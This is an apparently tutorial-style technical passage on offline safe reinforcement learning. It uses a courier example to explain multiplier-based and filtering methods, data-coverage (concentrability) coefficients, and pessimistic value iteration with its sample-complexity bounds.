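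Evaluating cost on the training data makes these errors more likely, because the same lucky samples can make a policy look good in both steps. Splitting the log avoids this. If the learner trains on one half, the K policies for the K multipliers are fixed before it uses the other half to estimate cost, so it can apply a union bound to the K cost estimates as well. However, splitting leaves less data for both training and evaluation, and the cautious courier's log already has few shortcut trips.

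### Replacing the cost estimate with a bandit

Chemingui and colleagues designed a second version of O3SRL to avoid estimating costs. It treats the choice among K fixed values of the multiplier λ as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly picks one option and sees only that option's result. EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, assigns each value a probability and draws one each round. It then lowers the drawn value's probability according to the score of the policy trained with it. EXP3 divides this score by the probability of drawing that value, to make up for the rounds in which it wasn't drawn. The algorithm needs only the policy's score at the value just drawn, and the "stochastic" oracle supplies a noisy but unbiased estimate of that score.

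Theorem 2 puts the resulting error at roughly

ε₀ + √(K/T) + 1/K

leaving out logarithms and factors for the horizon. The middle term is the regret of EXP3, and the last one comes from allowing only K multipliers. Choosing K close to the cube root of T balances them. With a million rounds and 100 multipliers, each is about 0.01, while a no-regret rule for continuous λ would have an error of about 0.001.

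But the proof uses a regret bound that doesn't apply to this algorithm. EXP3's bound requires the score of every option to be fixed before the draw, and O3SRL trains the policy after drawing the multiplier. This can make the theorem fail even with an exact oracle. Give the courier ten multipliers: 0, 0.13, 0.26, 0.39, 0.52 and so on up to 1.17. Since the oracle always returns the best policy for the multiplier drawn, each multiplier always produces the same score:

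| Multiplier | Policy returned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | Shortcut | 0.805 |
| 0.39 | Shortcut | 0.7075 |
| 0.52 | Road | 0.73 |
| 0.65 | Road | 0.7625 |

EXP3 favors the multiplier with the lowest score, so in the long run it almost always draws 0.39, and the mixture takes the shortcut nearly every time. The theorem gives a long-run equilibrium error of about 1/K = 0.1, but the actual error approaches 0.585. A finer grid doesn't necessarily help, because the same thing happens whenever the closest multiplier below 0.4 is less than a third as far from 0.4 as the closest one above.

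The order of the steps can be corrected by training the policy on the average multiplier under EXP3's current probabilities, then drawing a multiplier and scoring the policy with it. But scoring the policy at a multiplier it wasn't trained on requires the off-policy evaluation that the bandit was meant to avoid.

The version that Chemingui and colleagues tested starts from the previous policy and trains for only ten steps after each draw. Its policy therefore reflects many recent multipliers, not just the last one, which may be why it avoids this failure in practice. This version also returns the last policy instead of the mixture, and Theorem 2 doesn't cover either change.

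### Estimating costs openly

The scheme of alternating between offline RL and multiplier updates comes from *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019). Each round, the method trains a policy on the merged score with fitted Q iteration, which repeatedly fits a function to the estimated value of each action. It then estimates the policy's reward and cost with an explicit second oracle, a similar procedure called fitted Q evaluation, and uses the estimates to update the multipliers. It also trains and evaluates a second policy at the average multiplier to check how far the current mixture is from an equilibrium.

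Chemingui and colleagues count two calls to offline RL and four to off-policy evaluation in each round, compared with one call to offline RL in O3SRL. They also argue that evaluation errors can grow exponentially over the rounds. The errors don't grow this way in Le and colleagues' analysis, because averaging over rounds also averages the errors. Their bound on the main objective includes the evaluation error once, multiplied by 2 + B, where B is the cap on the multipliers.

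Their guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the data cover all policies and that the fitted functions can represent every value update. The step from equilibrium to safety is different from the one above. Let ω be the duality gap, which is the most that changing the policy could raise the score plus the most that changing the multiplier could lower it. As measured by the estimated costs, the mixture exceeds each limit by at most

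2(C̄ + ω)/B

where C̄ is the largest possible value of the main objective. The user doesn't have to know λ*, but the bound doesn't go to zero as ω does. For the courier, with B = 5 and ω = 0.02, it is about 0.41, while the earlier derivation gives 0.02/4.6, or about 0.004. Getting their bound down to 0.01 would take a cap of about 204. Since the number of rounds in their convergence result grows with the square of the cap, that means about 1,700 times as many rounds.

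The published theorem is weaker than this lemma because it replaces C̄ with C̄ + BḠ, where Ḡ is the largest possible constraint cost. The bound on the excess is then more than 2Ḡ, which every policy satisfies, so the lemma is the useful result.

The proof also has the data-reuse problem. It bounds the training and evaluation errors in each round with probability 1 − δ, then averages over all the rounds without dividing δ among them. Using a grid of multipliers and splitting the dataset would fix this, but would require modestly more data.

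Le and colleagues trained the method on 5,000 trajectories from a small grid world with holes in the ice, and limited the rate of falling in to about 75% of the behaviour policy's rate. The learned policy stayed within this limit throughout and reached the goal more often than the behaviour policy. In a simulated car race with limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane, early mixtures braked too much, but the final one met both limits.

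### Filtering actions by their cost

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024), which predates O3SRL, introduced CAPS, a method with no multiplier to tune during training. CAPS runs offline RL once to maximise reward and once to minimise cost. At each step, the trained policies output candidate actions. For each candidate, CAPS adds up the cost so far, the cost of the action and the lowest expected cost of finishing the task from there. It discards any action whose total is over the limit, then picks the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it picks the candidate with the lowest expected cost.

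For a single delivery, CAPS would always choose the road, because the shortcut costs 1 and the limit is 0.25. This earns 0.6, which is less than the quarter mixture earns. Over four deliveries with a total limit of 1, it would take the shortcut once and then the road three times, for an average reward of 0.7.

The safety guarantee assumes that the estimate of the lowest achievable cost is exact. If a policy can meet the limit κ from the start, then over T steps the expected cost of CAPS is at most

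κ + Tη

where η measures luck in the environment: the largest difference in lowest achievable cost between two states that could follow the same action. In a deterministic environment η is zero and the limit holds exactly. With 200 steps, η = 0.1 and κ = 10, the bound is 30, or three times the limit.

If the cost estimates can be wrong by up to e, the same proof adds 2e per step to the bound. In this example, an error of 0.05 would raise the bound from 30 to 50. An offline RL oracle guarantees a policy with nearly the lowest cost, but it doesn't guarantee cost estimates this accurate, because a policy can be nearly optimal even when the estimate of its cost is far off.

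The CAPS experiments give some evidence that cost estimates need to be more accurate than reward estimates. When the researchers used fitted Q evaluation to estimate both cost and reward for each policy, the method often judged safe actions to be over the limit and earned low rewards. When they used fitted Q evaluation only for reward, the results were close to those of the original method. Their explanation is that choosing between actions requires only the right ranking of rewards, while checking a limit requires the actual cost.

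### Learning only a safe starting point

StepMix requires much less of the offline data. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduces it for a learner that can also act in the environment. The safety constraint is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward stays above a floor in every episode of training. This is a special case of a cost limit, with lost reward as the cost.

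The algorithm starts from a baseline policy known to be safe. As it gathers data, it builds policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps of an episode and then switch to a riskier policy. It calculates a conservative estimate of each combined policy's value and moves away from the baseline only as far as that estimate stays above the minimum value required for safety.

If no safe baseline is available, the learner can get one from a log. Li and colleagues use VI-LCB, an offline method that plans with low estimates of value, so it avoids actions with little data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of logged trajectories they need is

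H⁵ × S × A / m²

where H is the length of an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and m is half the margin by which the behaviour policy clears the floor. Half of the margin absorbs errors in offline learning, and the other half leaves room to explore.

The cautious courier earns 0.604 per delivery. With a floor of 0.5, m is 0.052 and the formula gives about 740 deliveries, rising to about 2,700 with a floor of 0.55. If the behaviour policy earns less than the floor, the theorem doesn't apply.

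Li and colleagues note that any offline algorithm would work if it returns an approximately safe policy with high probability. StepMix calls the algorithm only once, with a reward function fixed in advance, so its proof needs no union bound over multipliers. The learned policy also only has to come close to the behaviour policy, whose states and actions the log records. O3SRL's oracle has to come close to the best policy at every multiplier it tries, even if the log contains few of that policy's actions.

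## What it means for data to cover a policy

O3SRL's oracle can find a good policy at every weight on cost only if the dataset contains enough of the states and actions those policies visit. Theorists call this coverage and measure it by comparing a policy's occupancy measure, d_π(s, a), with the data distribution μ(s, a), which is the probability that a record contains state s and action a. In the cautious courier's log, μ is 0.99 for the road and 0.01 for the shortcut. Some definitions of coverage require the data to include everything that could happen, while others require only what one good policy does.

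### A minimum share for every state and action

The most demanding condition is

μ_min = min μ(s, a) > 0

where the minimum is over every state–action pair that some policy can reach. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, call this the strongest assumption in offline RL. It rules out any behaviour policy that never takes some available action, so even the records of a flawless expert fail if the expert always makes the same choice.

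Theorems usually use the inverse, 1/μ_min, which is 100 for the cautious courier. If all pairs of S states and A actions are reachable, the smallest share is at most 1/(SA), so 1/μ_min is at least SA.

Papers define this minimum differently. *Near-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Double Variance Reduction* takes it only over pairs that the behaviour policy visits. For a courier who never takes the shortcut, Yin and Wang's minimum is 0, while the visited-pairs minimum is 1. A high value of the visited-pairs minimum therefore doesn't by itself show that the data cover an optimal policy. The paper also requires the data to include every pair that some optimal policy could lead to from any earlier state and action.

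### Comparing the data with every policy

A minimum share penalises data for lacking events that are rare in reality. Suppose ice forms on one morning in 1,000, and a bolder courier tosses a coin to choose the route. A shortcut trip on ice then has a share of 0.0005, so 1/μ_min is 2,000. But no policy can make ice more common, and a policy that always takes the shortcut makes such trips only twice as often as this courier.

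All-policy concentrability uses this ratio:

C_all = max d_π(s, a)/μ(s, a), over all policies, states and actions

Here it is 2. Since d_π never exceeds 1, C_all is at most 1/μ_min, so a minimum share implies all-policy concentrability. With finitely many states and actions, a finite C_all also implies that every reachable state-action pair has a positive share, though it may be tiny.

In some problems, no dataset has a small C_all. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the example of a tree in which every choice leads to a new state. After 20 two-way choices there are about a million possible endings, each of which some policy always reaches. The records of the last step are divided among all the endings, so at least one ending has a millionth of them or less. For the policy that always reaches that ending, the ratio there is a million or more.

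Other problems have a structure that prevents this. In a low-rank MDP, the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of d fixed patterns. Jiang and Xie explain that some data distribution then has a C_all of at most A × d, where A is the number of actions, however many states there are. With two actions and ten patterns, the bound is 20. But this only shows that suitable data could exist, and a log collected for another purpose may have a much larger C_all.

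*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on learning without assumptions about the value function, takes the maximum over a chosen class of policies instead of all policies. If the courier's learner considers only policies that take the shortcut at most a quarter of the time, the maximum falls from 100 to 25. The thesis also describes a stronger condition, pushforward concentrability, which compares the data with the probability of each transition. Its coefficient doesn't depend on the policy class and can be arbitrarily larger than the ordinary one.

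### Covering one policy

Single-policy concentrability drops the maximum over policies:

C_π = max d_π(s, a)/μ(s, a), over all states and actions

The coefficient for an optimal policy is usually written C*. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu et al., 2021) uses C* to place datasets on a scale. At C* = 1, the data distribution equals the optimal policy's occupancy measure, so the learner could simply imitate the data. C* can't be lower than 1, because both distributions sum to 1.

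For the cautious courier's log, the ratios are:

| Policy | Road | Shortcut | C_π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the road | 1/0.99 = 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Quarter mixture | 0.75/0.99 = 0.76 | 0.25/0.01 = 25 | 25 |
| Always the shortcut | 0 | 1/0.01 = 100 | 100 |

C_all is 100, the coefficient of the worst-covered policy. The best permitted policy has a coefficient of 25, although a safety algorithm may also need the data to cover other policies at intermediate steps.

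The ratio matters because it limits how much an error can grow when the learner moves from the data to the policy. If e(s, a) is any error that is never negative, then

average of e under d_π ≤ C_π × average of e under μ

because each term d_π × e equals (d_π/μ) × μ × e, and the ratio is at most C_π. The earlier regression oracle predicted 0 for a shortcut worth 1, which gave a mean squared error of 0.01 on the data. For the policy that always takes the shortcut, the bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is exactly its squared error.

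A finite C* requires only that the data include every pair that the optimal policy visits. Yin and Wang describe this as arguably the weakest assumption under which a learner can accurately learn the optimal value. They also point out that C* reflects only the worst-covered pair, and the ratio may be much smaller for other pairs.

Suppose 1% of mornings are wet, and another courier takes the shortcut on half of dry mornings and 1% of wet ones. For the policy that always takes the shortcut, the ratio is 2 on dry mornings and 100 on wet ones, so C_π is 100. The average ratio across all mornings is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), which studies how to learn rewards from ratings and comparisons, uses an average of this kind.

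### Clipping the ratio

C* can also be large because the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in one state. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the numerator:

C*_clipped = max min{d*(s, a), 1/S}/μ(s, a)

where d* is the optimal policy's occupancy measure. Suppose there are ten districts, and the optimal policy spends 91% of its time in one and 1% in each of the others. The data contain only the optimal policy's actions and are spread evenly over the districts. C* is then 0.91/0.1 = 9.1, but the clipped coefficient is 0.1/0.1 = 1. A tenth of the data may be plenty for learning about one district, however often the policy visits it.

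Clipping never increases the coefficient, and it can't reduce it by more than a factor of S, because min{d*, 1/S} is at least d*/S. The conditions so far therefore form a chain:

1/μ_min ≥ C_all ≥ C* ≥ C*_clipped ≥ C*/S

Clipping changes how much data a theorem requires, but it can't make a dataset cover a policy that it didn't already cover. It also makes no difference in the courier problem, which has only one state.

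### Covering features instead of actions

All these ratios treat each state–action pair as unrelated to the others. In a linear model, each pair has a list of numbers, its features φ(s, a), and its value is a weighted sum of them. A learner can therefore use records of some actions to estimate the value of others.

Feature coverage requires the data to vary in every direction of the feature space:

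σ_min = min average of (u · φ)² under μ > 0

where the minimum is over directions u of length 1. Che notes that for ordinary prediction, this is enough for learning from a reasonable amount of data if the true function is linear. If every pair has a feature of its own, σ_min is simply the smallest share of any pair, so the condition is the same as the minimum share.

Suppose a third route follows the road for half the way and the shortcut for the rest. If the road has features (1, 0) and the shortcut (0, 1), this hybrid route has (½, ½). The cautious courier has never taken it, so its concentrability coefficient is infinite. But if reward is linear in the features, the hybrid is worth (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8, and the learner can work this out from trips on the other two routes.

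The single-policy version for linear models is

max [average of (u · φ)² under d_π] / [average of (u · φ)² under μ], over all directions u

For the hybrid route, this is 0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01, or about 25. This quantity is never larger than C_π, and if every feature vector has norm at most 1, it is at most 1/σ_min for every policy. Feature coverage therefore implies the single-policy version.

Feature coverage and all-policy concentrability don't imply each other. The cautious courier's log covers both feature directions but has an infinite ratio for the hybrid. If the hybrid were the only route open, a log of hybrid trips would cover every possible policy perfectly, but its features would all lie along one line.

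### Coefficients tied to a function class

Jiang and Xie extend this idea to any class F of value functions. For each function f in F, let T_π f be the result of one value update: the reward plus the discounted value that f gives the next state when π chooses the next action. The difference f − T_π f, called the Bellman error, is zero for the true value function of π. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over all f in F, of

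[average of (f − T_π f)² under d_π] / [average of (f − T_π f)² under μ]

In the courier's one-step problem, T_π f is just the reward. If F allows any pair of values for the road and the shortcut, the coefficient for the shortcut is 100. If the learner knows that the shortcut's reward is exactly 0.4 higher than the road's, every f in F is wrong by the same amount on both routes, so the coefficient is 1. A road trip is then as useful as a shortcut trip for learning the shortcut's value.

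A smaller coefficient averages the errors under d_π before squaring them, so positive and negative errors can cancel. For the quarter mixture, with no restriction on F, this gives

0.75²/0.99 + 0.25²/0.01 ≈ 6.8

instead of 25. Jiang and Xie show that this is enough for estimating the value of π, because the error in that estimate is the average Bellman error under d_π times the effective horizon. It doesn't ensure that the estimated value function is accurate for each state and action.

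"Data diversity" and the "policy transfer coefficient" also compare a function class's errors under the policy with its errors under the data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* similarly narrows the all-policy condition by counting only actions that some candidate function ranks highest.

For learners that estimate a model of the environment, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares a candidate model's errors under the policy with its errors under the data. Taking the worst candidate gives a "robust" coefficient, which is at most C_π if the true model is among the candidates. Averaging over a Bayesian distribution of models gives a coefficient that is no larger and sometimes smaller. But this average depends on a prior, so if the log has no shortcut trips, a low coefficient for the shortcut may mostly reflect the user's prior beliefs.

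These measures also depend on assumptions about the function class. The linear formula for a single policy assumes Bellman completeness, which means applying the Bellman update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Without it, theorists evaluating policies with linear models have used different coverage measures. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proposes a measure based on how the features change from step to step, and shows that it reduces to the standard linear measure when completeness holds.

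### Why some coverage is necessary

The earlier two-world argument also applies to a courier who takes the shortcut rarely rather than never. Suppose, again leaving out the cost limit, that the road is worth 0.6 and the shortcut is worth either 1 or 0, with no noise. The chance that 200 records from the cautious courier include no shortcut trips is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13.4%. In that case, the learner can't tell the two worlds apart.

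A policy that takes the shortcut with probability q has a suboptimality gap of 0.4(1 − q) in the first world and 0.6q in the second. For a gap below 0.24, q has to be above 0.4 in the first world and below 0.4 in the second. No q satisfies both, so for any ε below 0.24, any policy the learner returns fails in at least one world. Even if the learner picks q at random, its chances of failing in the two worlds, given a log without shortcut trips, add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. In that world, the overall chance of failure is at least 13.4%/2 = 6.7%.

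For other coefficients and other numbers of records n, the same argument gives a failure probability of at least

½ × (1 − 1/C)ⁿ

where C is the shortcut's concentrability coefficient. Reducing this to δ takes roughly C × ln(1/(2δ)) records. With C = 100 and δ = 5%, that is 230, and with C = 1,000, it is about 2,300. If the behaviour policy never takes the shortcut, C is infinite and the failure probability is at least 1/2 for any number of records. Steier likewise says that reliable improvement is impossible when C* is infinite, unless the learner can make further assumptions. The linear model that made the hybrid route learnable is one such assumption.

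A dataset of 299 records has a 95% chance of including at least one shortcut trip (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). That is enough data here only because the rewards have no noise.

Li, Shi and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks with many steps. They construct two MDPs that are hard to distinguish using the data. If the dataset is smaller than a threshold proportional to S times the clipped coefficient, every learner has at least a 1/8 chance of missing the target in one of them.

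The two-world argument also shows that C* depends on the optimal policy as well as the dataset. If the shortcut is worth 1, the optimal policy always takes it and C* is 100. If the shortcut is worth 0, the optimal policy stays on the road and C* is 1.01. The data distribution over routes is the same in both cases, so a user can't calculate C* from it without knowing which policy is optimal.

Assuming a small C* therefore rules out some possible worlds. If a user knew that C* was below 2, the optimal route would account for more than half of the trips on average. The cautious courier almost always takes the road, so the road would have to be the better choice. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, in one-state problems like this one, the expected loss from picking the most common action falls exponentially with the number of records. But this method doesn't use the rewards, so the user is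 relying on the courier's judgement.

### Coverage in the log itself

All these coefficients depend on μ, the distribution that produced the data, but the learner has only the records. Under the cautious courier's distribution, the shortcut has a coefficient of 100 at every dataset size, yet 13.4% of 200-record logs contain no shortcut trips. If we compute the coefficient from the actual shares in a 200-record log instead of μ, it is infinite when the log has no shortcut trips and 50 when it has four.

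Chen and colleagues prove a lemma implying that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state-action pair with an expected count above 8 ln(Sn/δ) appears at least a twelfth as often as expected. For the courier's shortcut and δ = 5%, the lemma starts to apply at about 9,750 deliveries, when the expected count is 97.5, and it guarantees at least nine shortcut trips. A direct calculation gives about 80 or more in 95% of logs. The lemma's bound is much lower partly because it covers every state and action at once.

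### Separate transitions and whole trajectories

These calculations treat records as independent, but real records often come in groups. Suppose the cautious courier picks a route each morning and uses it for all 20 of that day's deliveries. The shortcut still makes up 1% of deliveries on average, but 200 records now reflect only ten choices, so the chance that the log has no shortcut trips is 0.99¹⁰, about 90%. The log would need to cover 299 days, or 5,980 deliveries, to have a 95% chance of including the shortcut.

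Rashidinejad and colleagues justify the independence assumption by pointing to experience replay, a common method in which a learner draws past transitions in random order. Shuffling reorders the records, but the log would still contain only ten days. Chen and colleagues say that theorists can often extend results for independent samples to a single long trajectory.

Covering whole trajectories is much harder than covering states and actions. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy chooses at random. Every deterministic policy has a concentrability coefficient of 2, however long the task is. But a particular sequence of 20 actions appears only about once in a million trajectories, so importance weighting needs an enormous dataset. Methods that use the state can combine records from different trajectories, because every trajectory passes through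 the same state. They lose this advantage in the tree, where no two sequences of choices lead to the same state.

Independent draws can also include states that no policy could reach. Che's example is a cleaning robot whose data include transitions from a shelf it can't climb onto. Since d_π is zero there, these records don't add to any concentrability coefficient. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state, the records are only wasted data. But if it fits one function to all the states, they can distort its estimates for states the robot visits. Trajectories from a real behaviour policy can't contain unreachable states. They also record the rewards over several consecutive steps, which a learner can use instead of relying on its own estimate after every step.

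## When covered data suffice in small problems

Without extra assumptions about the problem, a learner needs data with a finite C*, the single-policy concentrability coefficient of an optimal policy. In a tabular problem, where every state and action can be listed in a table, a finite C* is also sufficient. The learner keeps a separate estimate for each entry, so it doesn't have to assume anything about how the entries are related. It must still account for the uncertainty in its estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data.

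### One lucky record

A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward can be misled by one lucky record, as in the two-action example from Chen and colleagues. The risk grows with the number of rarely tried actions. Suppose, ignoring the cost limit, that a courier's log has 980 deliveries by road, each with a reward of 0.6, and one delivery along each of 20 side streets. A side street gives a reward of 1 on one trip in five and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.2. The chance that at least one of the 20 side-street trips earned 1 is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If one did, the learner picks a side street and loses 0.4 in expected reward per delivery, even though 98% of the logged deliveries went by road, the best choice.

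Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that this can happen with a log of any size from 500 records up. For each size, they construct a one-state problem with C* no higher than 1.1 in which the best-average rule has an expected loss of almost 0.3.

Their remedy is pessimism, which means valuing each action at the low end of what the data allow. The learner subtracts a penalty from each average and picks the action with the highest result. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty for an action with n records is

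b = √(ln(2A/δ) / 2n)

where A is the number of actions. (An action with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.) By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that every action's true value is within b of its average.

With 21 routes and δ = 2.5%, the penalty is 1.93 for a side street and 0.06 for the road. A side street whose only trip had a reward of 1 therefore scores −0.93, the road scores 0.54, and the learner picks the road.

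Let a* be the best action, â the one the learner picks, r the true values and r̂ the averages. If the penalties are large enough to cover the errors, then

r(a*) ≤ r̂(a*) + b(a*) = [r̂(a*) − b(a*)] + 2b(a*) ≤ [r̂(â) − b(â)] + 2b(a*) ≤ r(â) + 2b(a*)

The middle inequality holds because â has the highest penalised average. So the learner loses at most 2b(a*), which depends on how often the log records the best action and not on how rarely it records the others. The log contains N/C* records of the best action on average. Allowing for an unlucky log with half that many, Rashidinejad and colleagues get

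gap ≤ 2√(C* ln(2A/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, provided that N is at least 8C* ln(1/δ).

A pessimistic learner can miss the best action when that action is rare in the log. In the cautious courier's log, the shortcut is worth 1 but makes up only 1% of deliveries. If every trip returns exactly its average reward, the shortcut's penalised average overtakes the road's at 13 shortcut trips, or about 1,300 deliveries. With a shorter log, the learner stays on the road and loses 0.4. The formula guarantees a gap below 0.4 only once the log contains about 12,700 deliveries.

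### Pessimistic value iteration

In a task with many steps, the learner also has to estimate where each action leads. VI-LCB, short for value iteration with lower confidence bounds, applies the same penalty idea to this problem. Li, Shi and colleagues analyse a version that works as follows when the reward function is known:

1. For each state s and action a, count the records N(s, a). Estimate the probability of each next state as its share of those records.
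2. Set the value V(s) of every state to 0.
3. For every state and action, calculate Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average V of the next state, using the estimated probabilities) − b(s, a). Replace any negative result with 0.
4. Set V(s) to the highest Q(s, a) in that state, and go back to step 3.
5. When the values have settled, return the policy that takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) in each state.

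An action that never appears in the log gets a penalty of at least 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value, so its Q is 0. A state where every action is poorly recorded gets a low V, which lowers the Q of any action that leads there, however many records that action has.

Each round reduces the remaining error by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.9 and 4 million records, the error falls below one over the number of records after 167 rounds. Each round takes a single pass through the table, so computing time is rarely an obstacle in small problems.

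The penalty has to cover the error in the average next-state value. Rashidinejad and colleagues use one proportional to

1/((1 − γ)√N(s, a))

which allows for next-state values spread over the whole possible range. Li and colleagues use the spread that the data actually show. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their penalty is

σ/√N(s, a) + 1/((1 − γ)N(s, a))

where σ is the standard deviation of V over the recorded next states. With γ = 0.9, σ = 1 and 10,000 records, the first penalty is 0.1 and the second is 0.011.

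Reusing data complicates the proof because, after the first round, V depends on the same records as the estimated probabilities, and the usual error bounds assume that the two are independent. Rashidinejad and colleagues avoid this by using fresh records in each round. With γ = 0.9, their method would split 4 million records into 153 parts of about 26,000 each. Li and colleagues use the whole log in every round, which they justify by showing that V is nearly the same as values calculated without the records in question.

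### Why only the optimal policy's path matters

The one-state argument extends to many steps. Let V̂ be the final value estimates, π̂ the returned policy and V^π̂ its true value. Write PV̂ for the average of V̂ over next states using the true probabilities, and P̂V̂ for the same average using the estimated ones. The penalties are valid if, for every state and action,

γ × |P̂V̂ − PV̂| ≤ b(s, a)

The first half of the proof shows that V̂ never overestimates the returned policy. With valid penalties, subtracting b more than makes up for any error in P̂, so

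V̂(s) ≤ r(s, π̂(s)) + γPV̂

Replacing a negative Q with 0 doesn't affect this inequality, because the right-hand side is never negative. The true value satisfies it with equality, V^π̂(s) = r(s, π̂(s)) + γPV^π̂. Subtracting the equation from the inequality shows that the overestimate in any state is at most γ times the average overestimate in the next state. The largest overestimate is therefore at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive, since γ is below 1.

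The second half shows that V̂ isn't far below the optimal value V*. V̂(s) is the highest Q in state s, so it is at least the Q of the optimal action π*(s). For that action,

V̂(s) ≥ r + γP̂V̂ − b ≥ r + γPV̂ − 2b

while V*(s) = r + γPV*. Subtracting gives

V*(s) − V̂(s) ≤ 2b(s, π*(s)) + γ × (average of V* − V̂ in the next state)

The same inequality applies to the next state, and the one after that, always following the optimal policy. Adding up the discounted penalties along the way gives

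V* − V^π̂ ≤ V* − V̂ ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) × sum over s of d*(s) × b(s, π*(s))

where d*(s) is how often the optimal policy visits state s. The first inequality is the result of the first half. Chen and colleagues give a full version of this proof that also covers stopping after a finite number of rounds.

The bound includes only penalties for states and actions on the optimal policy's path. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.02 everywhere on that path, the gap is at most 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, even if every other penalty is at its maximum of about 10. The learner may badly undervalue actions that the optimal policy never takes, but this does no harm because matching the optimal policy doesn't require them.

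The second half holds even if π* is not optimal. Rashidinejad and colleagues state their version for any comparator policy, so VI-LCB does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well. If a log contains no shortcut trips, that policy is "always the road".

### How much data the learner needs

The definition of C* turns this inequality into a number of records. The log contains at least N × d*(s)/C* records of the optimal action in state s on average. With the simpler of the two penalties, state s then contributes about

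(1/(1 − γ)) × √(C* × d*(s)/N)

to the sum, leaving out logarithms. The visit frequencies d*(s) add up to 1, so their square roots add up to at most √S, where S is the number of states. The gap is therefore at most about

(2/(1 − γ)²) × √(S × C*/N)

To get a gap of ε, N has to be of the order of S × C*/((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound has (1 − γ)⁵ instead, because splitting the log into parts costs one more factor of the horizon. Li and colleagues get (1 − γ)³. They don't split the log, and their penalty benefits from the fact that next-state values can't vary by the maximum amount at every step of a trajectory. They prove that

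N ≈ S × C*/((1 − γ)³ε²)

is enough, up to a constant and a logarithm, for any ε up to the largest possible value. Their lower bound has the same form, so no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. VI-LCB is therefore an offline RL oracle in the full sense for tabular problems with a finite C*.

For example, take a problem with S = 100, γ = 0.9 and C* = 10. Values range from 0 to 10, and the user wants a gap of at most ε = 0.5. The formula gives

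100 × 10/(0.001 × 0.25) = 4 million records

before constants and logarithms. Changing one quantity at a time has these effects:

| Change | Records needed |
|---|---|
| C* from 10 to 1,000 | 100 times as many (400 million) |
| ε from 0.5 to 0.05 | 100 times as many |
| γ from 0.9 to 0.99 | 1,000 times as many |
| δ from 5% to 0.1% | about 1.16 times as many |

The failure probability δ appears only inside the logarithm ln(NS/((1 − γ)δ)), which is already about 25 here because of the other terms, so reducing δ to one in a million would take only about 43% more data. Poor coverage has a stronger effect because the amount of data required grows in direct proportion to C*.

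The number of actions doesn't appear in the formula, although it can affect C*. If the data are spread evenly over all S × A pairs, the clipped version of C* is at most A. Li and colleagues' bound also holds with the clipped version, so it becomes S × A/((1 − γ)³ε²). Chen and colleagues show that this is the best possible rate for a learner with a simulator that can sample any action in any state. With near-expert data, where C* is close to 1, an offline learner can need only about 1/A as many records.

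VI-LCB doesn't require C* as an input, so a user can run it on any log. However, the gap for the same run could be 0.5 or 5, depending on C*, which the user doesn't know.

The theorem is also much more informative about how the data requirement grows than about its size. Li and colleagues give constants of about 3 million for the upper bound and 1/25,088 for the lower bound, and describe them as conservative. When γ = 0.9, the lower bound applies only to ε below about 0.24. At ε = 0.2, the formula without the constants gives 25 million records. With the constants included, the theorems prove that about 1,000 records are too few and that about 3.5 quadrillion are enough, so a user couldn't use them to check whether a particular log is long enough.

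### Records from whole trajectories

These results assume independent records. For tasks with a fixed number of steps H, Li and colleagues also prove a bound for logs of whole trajectories, which requires about H³ × S × C*/ε² trajectories, or H⁴ × S × C*/ε² transitions. The exponent on H is higher partly because the transition probabilities can differ from step to step, so the learner has to estimate a separate table for each step.

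Transitions within a trajectory depend on each other, so the algorithm first thins the data. It splits the set of trajectories in half and counts the visits to each state at each step in the first half. It then subtracts a safety margin from each count and draws that many transitions at random from the second half. This makes the number of transitions drawn almost independent of their content.

The margin for a count of n is 10√(n × ln(HS/δ)). With H = 10, S = 100 and δ = 5%, thinning keeps about 6,850 transitions from the second half of the data for a state with 10,000 visits in the first half, but only about five for a state with 1,000. Thinning doesn't change the rate, but it would waste most of the data in a small log.

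### Faster learning from near-expert data

The gap usually shrinks like 1/√N, but Rashidinejad and colleagues show that it can shrink like 1/N when the data come almost entirely from an optimal policy. Their bounds on the expected gap, leaving out logarithms, are:

| | Upper bound for VI-LCB | Lower bound for any learner |
|---|---|---|
| C* within about 1/N of 1 | S/((1 − γ)⁴N) | S/((1 − γ)²N) |
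| Larger C* | √(S × C*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | √(S × (C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |

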